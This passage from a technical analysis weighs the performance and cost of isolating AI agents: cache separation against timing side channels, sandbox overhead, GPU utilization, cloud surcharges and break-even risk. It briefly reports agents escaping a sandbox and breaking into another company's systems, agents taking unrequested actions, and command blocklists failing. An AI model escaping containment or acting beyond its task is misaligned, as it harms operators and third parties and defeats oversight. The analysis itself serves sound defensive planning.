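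Larger models can slow down more. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that full separation increased the time to first token by 50% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and by 118% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper's system, SafeKV, separates only text it classifies as sensitive, which reduced the increases to 12% and 34%.

The overhead of separate caches depends heavily on how much text the tenants have in common. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) varied this overlap among ten users who sent 100 requests each. When users repeated their own prompts but shared no text with one another, separate caches were about as fast as a shared one. When all the repetition was between users, separate caches produced no matches. The paper's system lets users share a prefix until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious. It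 reduced latency by up to 30% compared with full separation, which means that full separation took up to 43% longer. On average, the system stayed within 5–10% of a fully shared cache.

Selective methods protect less than full separation does. Pennas and colleagues found that both their system and their own version of SafeKV left 3–4% of prompts unprotected, and they recommend full separation where that is unacceptable. Their version of SafeKV was also slower in most of their tests than its designers' results suggest. The small model checking for sensitive text ran on the same GPU as the main model and took up memory that the cache could have used.

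Two other methods keep more of the benefit:

- Addagada proposes sharing only the standard instructions at the start of a prompt and separating everything after them. If 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are standard, this should keep about 93% of the saving. With 1,500 standard tokens, it should keep about 63%. Both figures are estimates from the A100 measurements, not tests of a working system.
- Yan and Zhang leave the cache shared and hold back the answer when requests look suspicious, so that it arrives no sooner than it would without the cache. This resembles the padding in seL4, except that the GPU can work on other requests during the wait. An ordinary first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, almost the same as without protection, while a delayed one took 418.

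Full separation should slow long agent sessions only slightly. Each prompt in a session repeats the agent's earlier steps, which stay in its tenant's cache, so only the first request has to process the standard instructions again. In the Airlock tests, the model took about 6.5 seconds per step. Even if every step had lost the 0.12 seconds that Addagada's cache saved, the agent would have waited less than 2% longer for the model. A service that answers many short, unrelated requests with the same long instructions would lose far more time.

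Separate caches also need more GPU memory, because the server keeps a copy of the same text for every tenant. Llama 2 13B, one of the models that Pennas and colleagues tested, stores two sets of 5,120 numbers in each of its 40 layers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.8 MB per token, or 1.6 GB for 2,000 tokens of instructions. The GPU had 15.7 GB left for the cache after loading the model, enough for nine tenants' copies and little else. Many newer models store several times less per token, so more copies would fit.

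Hardware partitions have the same effect. If the two agents' companies each run a model on their own GPU or MIG partition, neither can reuse results from the other's cache. Tests with a single customer, such as the GPU-CC measurements, don't include this loss.

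## When the cost is low enough to adopt

Two formulas convert an overhead percentage into added waiting time and cost. For a typical coding agent, the extra computing time costs a fraction of a cent per request. Idle hardware, people's waiting time and the work of setting up the isolation usually cost far more.

### Waiting time

Isolation slows only the work inside the boundary, so its effect on a whole task is:

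added task time = share of time spent in isolated local work × slowdown of that work

If a coding agent waits for its model 70% of the time and isolation makes its local work take 15% longer, the whole task takes 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% longer, or 27 extra seconds on a ten-minute task. The 15% lies between the few per cent that virtual machines add to computation and the 20–40% that Maiti reports for file reads under gVisor.

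The share of time spent on local work varies widely between studies. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model at 71–98% of run time across its benchmarks, which leaves 2–29% for tools. The share for tools can be much higher in everyday use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Tools accounted for 59.8% of the time between a request and its final answer.

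| Type of work | Share of time in local work | Added task time at a 15% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks (*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*) | 1.9–2.3% | 0.3% |
| Various benchmarks (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*) | 2–29% | 0.3–4.4% |
| Web search (Choi and colleagues) | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Coding, tools only (*AgentCgroup*) | 13–24% | 2.0–3.6% |
| Coding (Choi and colleagues) | 39% | 5.9% |
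| Coding in daily use (Zhu and colleagues) | 59.8% | 9.0% |
| Answering questions from a local document store (Choi and colleagues) | 62% | 9.3% |

The 59.8% probably overstates the work that isolation would slow, because it includes questions to the user and sub-agents that call a model themselves. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the tool time. The median time per request was 0.3 seconds in tools and 28.8 seconds in the model. Isolation would therefore barely slow most requests, but one that consists mainly of a long build could take nearly the full 15% longer.

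Start-up adds a fixed delay, and better preparation can save more time than isolation adds. Sivaraman and colleagues replayed the code from 1,084 recorded data-analysis tasks, first in the benchmarks' own sandboxes and then in sandboxes of their own. Across all tasks, start-up time fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14, and total time fell 24%, from 4.40 hours to 3.35, which saved about 3.5 seconds per task. The totals appear to leave out the time an agent would spend waiting for its model, so the percentage reduction would be smaller for a complete task.

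### Idle hardware

The second formula covers hardware that an operator reserves for one security domain:

cost ratio of dedicated hardware = utilization when shared ÷ utilization when dedicated

Utilization here means the fraction of the hardware's capacity that does useful work. If a GPU is 60% utilized when several domains share it and 40% utilized when one domain has it alone, the same work costs 60 / 40 = 1.5 times as much on the dedicated GPU, even though no program runs more slowly. At an assumed rent of $11 an hour, an hour of useful GPU work costs $18.33 on the shared GPU and $27.50 on the dedicated one.

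Ordinary monitoring figures can make this ratio badly wrong. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster, notes that NVIDIA's standard tool can report 100% utilization for a job that uses one of an A100's 108 compute units. Isolation overhead also distorts the figure. If work that kept the dedicated GPU 40% busy takes 15% longer under isolation, the monitor shows 46% and the formula gives a ratio of 1.3. The correct ratio is 1.5, because the GPU still does the same useful work.

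Published estimates of GPU utilization are mostly low. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) collects figures from 5% to 50% and lists user reservations, GPUs scattered across machines, and a shortage of processors to go with them among the causes of idle GPUs. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) estimates that utilization averages below 30% at universities that give each researcher a separate GPU machine.

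These figures don't compare the same work on shared and dedicated hardware. *Harvest* (2026) cites a rare before-and-after result from ByteDance, where GPU memory use rose from 42% to 48% once programs could share a GPU, a ratio of 1.14 for memory only. The ratio can be much higher for agents' sandboxes. At the throughputs Li and colleagues measured for TideSand, each tool call would cost 3.8–10 times as much with fixed reservations as with sharing.

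A ratio of 1.5 is therefore plausible for a GPU but too low for mostly idle sandboxes. The ratio also depends on how much work the owner has. A company with enough agents to keep its own GPU 55% busy would pay only 9% more than on the shared GPU. Chrapek and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPU-CC did not work with MIG, so a small ranking model that fits in a seventh of a GPU would need a whole one, at up to seven times the cost.

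### One request at a time

Suppose a voice assistant handles one request at a time and must finish each answer within a second. Network transfer and prompt processing take 200 milliseconds, and the model then generates 60 tokens at 8 milliseconds each, for a total of 680 milliseconds. The time per token can rise by up to 67% before the answer is late.

A tuned GPU-CC server that adds a few per cent easily meets this limit. But the answer would take 1,246 milliseconds with the 118% increase that Verma and Drean measured for single requests on ordinary vLLM. A second server wouldn't help, because the delay arises within a single request. Someone who reads the answer as it appears can tolerate much more overhead. Chrapek and colleagues use a limit of 200 milliseconds per word, roughly the average reading speed, and even the slower server generates a token every 17 milliseconds.

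The price of each answer depends mainly on how much of the time the GPU is idle. If 720 requests arrive each hour and each needs half a second of GPU time, a dedicated GPU is busy 10% of the time. At $11 an hour, each answer costs 1.5 cents, six times as much as on a shared GPU that is busy 60% of the time. Even if GPU-CC doubled the GPU time per request, the dedicated GPU would still be idle 80% of the time, so the bill would stay the same.

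### What clouds charge

A large shared machine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), with 192 virtual processors and 768 GiB of memory, costs $9.68 an hour according to Holori's *AWS m7i.48xlarge Price*, a third-party price list from April 2026. A customer who wants servers free of other customers pays an extra $2 an hour per region, however many machines it rents there, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an hourly surcharge for AMD SEV-SNP of $0.00275 per virtual processor and $0.00037 per GiB of memory. The table applies these charges to the large machine.

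| Option | Extra charge per hour | Increase over the shared price |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, one machine | $2.00 | 21% |
| Dedicated, ten machines in one region | $0.20 each | 2% |
| Confidential VM, at Google's rates | $0.81 | 8% |

The figures in the dedicated rows hold if the machine's own price doesn't change, which AWS confirms only for spot instances, its discounted spare capacity. The last row mixes two companies' prices, so it shows only the rough size of the surcharge. If a confidential VM also makes a job take 5% longer, the job costs about 14% more in total.

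AWS's dedicated machines may share a server with other machines from the same account. An agent platform that runs all its customers' workloads from one account therefore can't isolate customers from each other just by paying the fee for dedicated machines.

A sandbox with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory is 1/96 of the large machine and costs about 10 cents an hour. The average request in the TraceLab data took 4.3 minutes and used $1.01 of model time at list prices. Running the sandbox for that long would cost 0.7 cents, and a 4.5% longer task would add 0.03 cents. A confidential VM would add about 0.06 cents at Google's rates.

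Leaving the sandbox open between requests costs far more. The average session lasted 8.2 hours, mostly because the agent was waiting for its user, and keeping a sandbox open that long costs 83 cents. The sandbox also makes up a larger share of the total cost when models are cheaper. If models cost a fortieth as much, roughly the fall in prices that Li and colleagues found, the average request would use 2.5 cents of model time and the sandbox would account for 22% of the cost. The 4.5% slowdown would still add only 1% to the total.

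Human waiting time costs more than either. A 4.5% increase adds about 12 seconds to the average request. That delay costs nothing if the agent runs overnight, but if a developer whose time costs $100 an hour waits for the result, it costs 32 cents, about a thousand times as much as the extra computing.

Stronger isolation might also save some of that time, because a developer who trusts the sandbox enough could turn off approval prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex tool calls took an average of 1.11 seconds longer than the commands themselves, and they suspect that approval prompts caused the longest delays. With 10.8 tool calls in the average request, the extra time adds up to about 12 seconds, as much as the slowdown in the example. Turning off approvals could recover only part of it, because the extra time also includes scheduling and starting each command.

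### Engineering work and hardware availability

Isolation can require changes to software that worked well without it. To run programs under SGX, Chrapek and colleagues used Gramine, a library that stands in for the operating system, and found that system calls Gramine only partly supports could slow a program considerably. TDX runs ordinary Linux, but users have to set up disk encryption themselves. TDX also did not use the 1 GB memory pages that the researchers had reserved to speed up address translation, which added another 3–5% overhead in a test with two processors.

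Finding the cause of a slowdown can also take longer. GPU-CC hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host, so monitoring and profiling tools that depend on them lose information. Asad and Grunseid disagree with Verma and Drean about why GPU-CC slows submissions, and an operator with the same problem could spend weeks on it without learning whether it can be fixed.

That work pays for itself sooner on a larger system. Suppose an engineer who costs $20,000 a month could remove a 10% throughput loss in one month. On a busy eight-GPU server at $88 an hour, the loss costs about $77,000 a year, so the work would pay for itself in a little over three months. On a single GPU, it would take about two years.

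Availability was a serious obstacle in 2025 but has improved. That year, Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* listed confidential H100s as a single machine type in three zones, and Chrapek and colleagues found them in full service only at Google and Microsoft. These machines couldn't transfer data directly between a GPU and the network, which limited transfers to 3 GB/s instead of 40 GB/s. By July 2026, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), Google offered confidential machines with Blackwell GPUs in all its regions, though only as a preview. Designs that depend on Arm CCA, such as Airlock, had no server processors to run on when their developers tested them.

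### The isolation that people use

Hosted platforms and personal tools isolate code differently. *SideKernel* reports that AWS uses Firecracker microVMs for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' code, and that the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use them. The sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build rely on operating-system rules or a language runtime. The difference makes sense because a hosted platform runs different customers' code on the same machines, while a laptop usually has one user.

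MicroVMs are no longer rare in separate sandbox products. *SideKernel* compares 22 of these products, and 12 give the agent its own operating-system kernel by default. None of the 22 is listed as using a TEE.

Most coding-agent users in the SideKernel survey ran no separate sandbox. Of 68 respondents, 26 used one, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one. Seven of those 35 considered the sandbox built into their agent sufficient. If those seven count as sandbox users, the total rises to 33, or 49%.

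Speed seems to be a minor reason for not using a separate sandbox. Among the 35 people who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and nine doubted that the benefit was worth the effort. No published answer from this group mentions speed, although *SideKernel* leaves out answers that only one person gave. Six of the seven who had stopped using one also said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. People who had used a sandbox complained more about set-up than about slowness.

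Convenience is therefore the better explanation, at least for this small group of mostly technical people. The survey can't show how many would object to the slowdown if setup were easy, and it doesn't cover companies that run thousands of agents.

### Hardware isolation by default or lighter sandboxes

The case for hardware isolation as the default became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The weakness of software rules also supports this case. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands. Depending on the method, 69.0–98.6% of the lists failed to block what they were meant to block. A microVM limits what an agent can reach on the host even if such a list fails.

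Supporters of lighter sandboxes can reply that a hardware boundary doesn't address the most common problems. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates up to 17.1%. Many such actions could happen inside the folder the agent has permission to change. An agent in SideKernel's microVM, for instance, could still delete the user's work in the current folder. Snapshots protect against that more directly, and Rashidi describes a system that can save or restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds.

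Both arguments depend on the expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do. Isolation is worth its cost if it reduces the expected loss by more than it adds to the bill. The table shows how likely an incident must be for preventing it to be worthwhile. It uses the 4.5% slowdown from the first example and the average TraceLab request, at 0.03 cents of computing and 32 cents of a developer's time.

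| Loss from one incident | Nobody waits for the agent | A developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| $500, such as half a day's lost work | One in 1.5 million requests | One in 1,550 requests |
| $1 million, such as a serious data breach | One in 3 billion requests | One in 3 million requests |

A microVM is worth more than a lighter sandbox only for the incidents that it would stop and the lighter sandbox would not. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million incident, an expected loss of $20,000. If a light sandbox would stop 80% of such incidents and a microVM 95%, the light sandbox would save an expected $16,000 a year and the microVM $3,000 more. At 100,000 requests a year, the extra $3,000 would cover the $32 of additional computing but not the $32,000 of developers' time.

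The 80% and 95% figures are invented, and better ones are hard to find. Rashidi reports that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The size of a typical loss is also uncertain, so an operator has to estimate both the percentages and the loss.

Even so, microVMs are a sensible default for agents that run unattended, especially on hosted platforms. The extra computing costs so little that it would pay for itself even if it prevented an incident only very rarely. Large platforms can also spread the set-up cost over more requests. A month of engineering adds $20 per request when spread over 1,000 requests, but only 20 cents when spread over 100,000.

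Lighter sandboxes are reasonable for a developer who watches an agent work on code that is backed up and contains no passwords. The potential loss is small, and the developer has to wait through every delay. This argument weakens as ready-made microVMs get easier to use, because much of their burden on individuals is setting them up.

Dedicated GPUs are much harder to justify. In the example with 60% and 40% utilization, reserving one adds about $32,000 a year, so to break even it would have to prevent a $1 million loss about once every 31 years. The agent that fixes bugs could work in a microVM on a shared server. The agent that searches confidential documents might justify its own GPU if a leak would cost that much and its company can't fill the GPU with other work.
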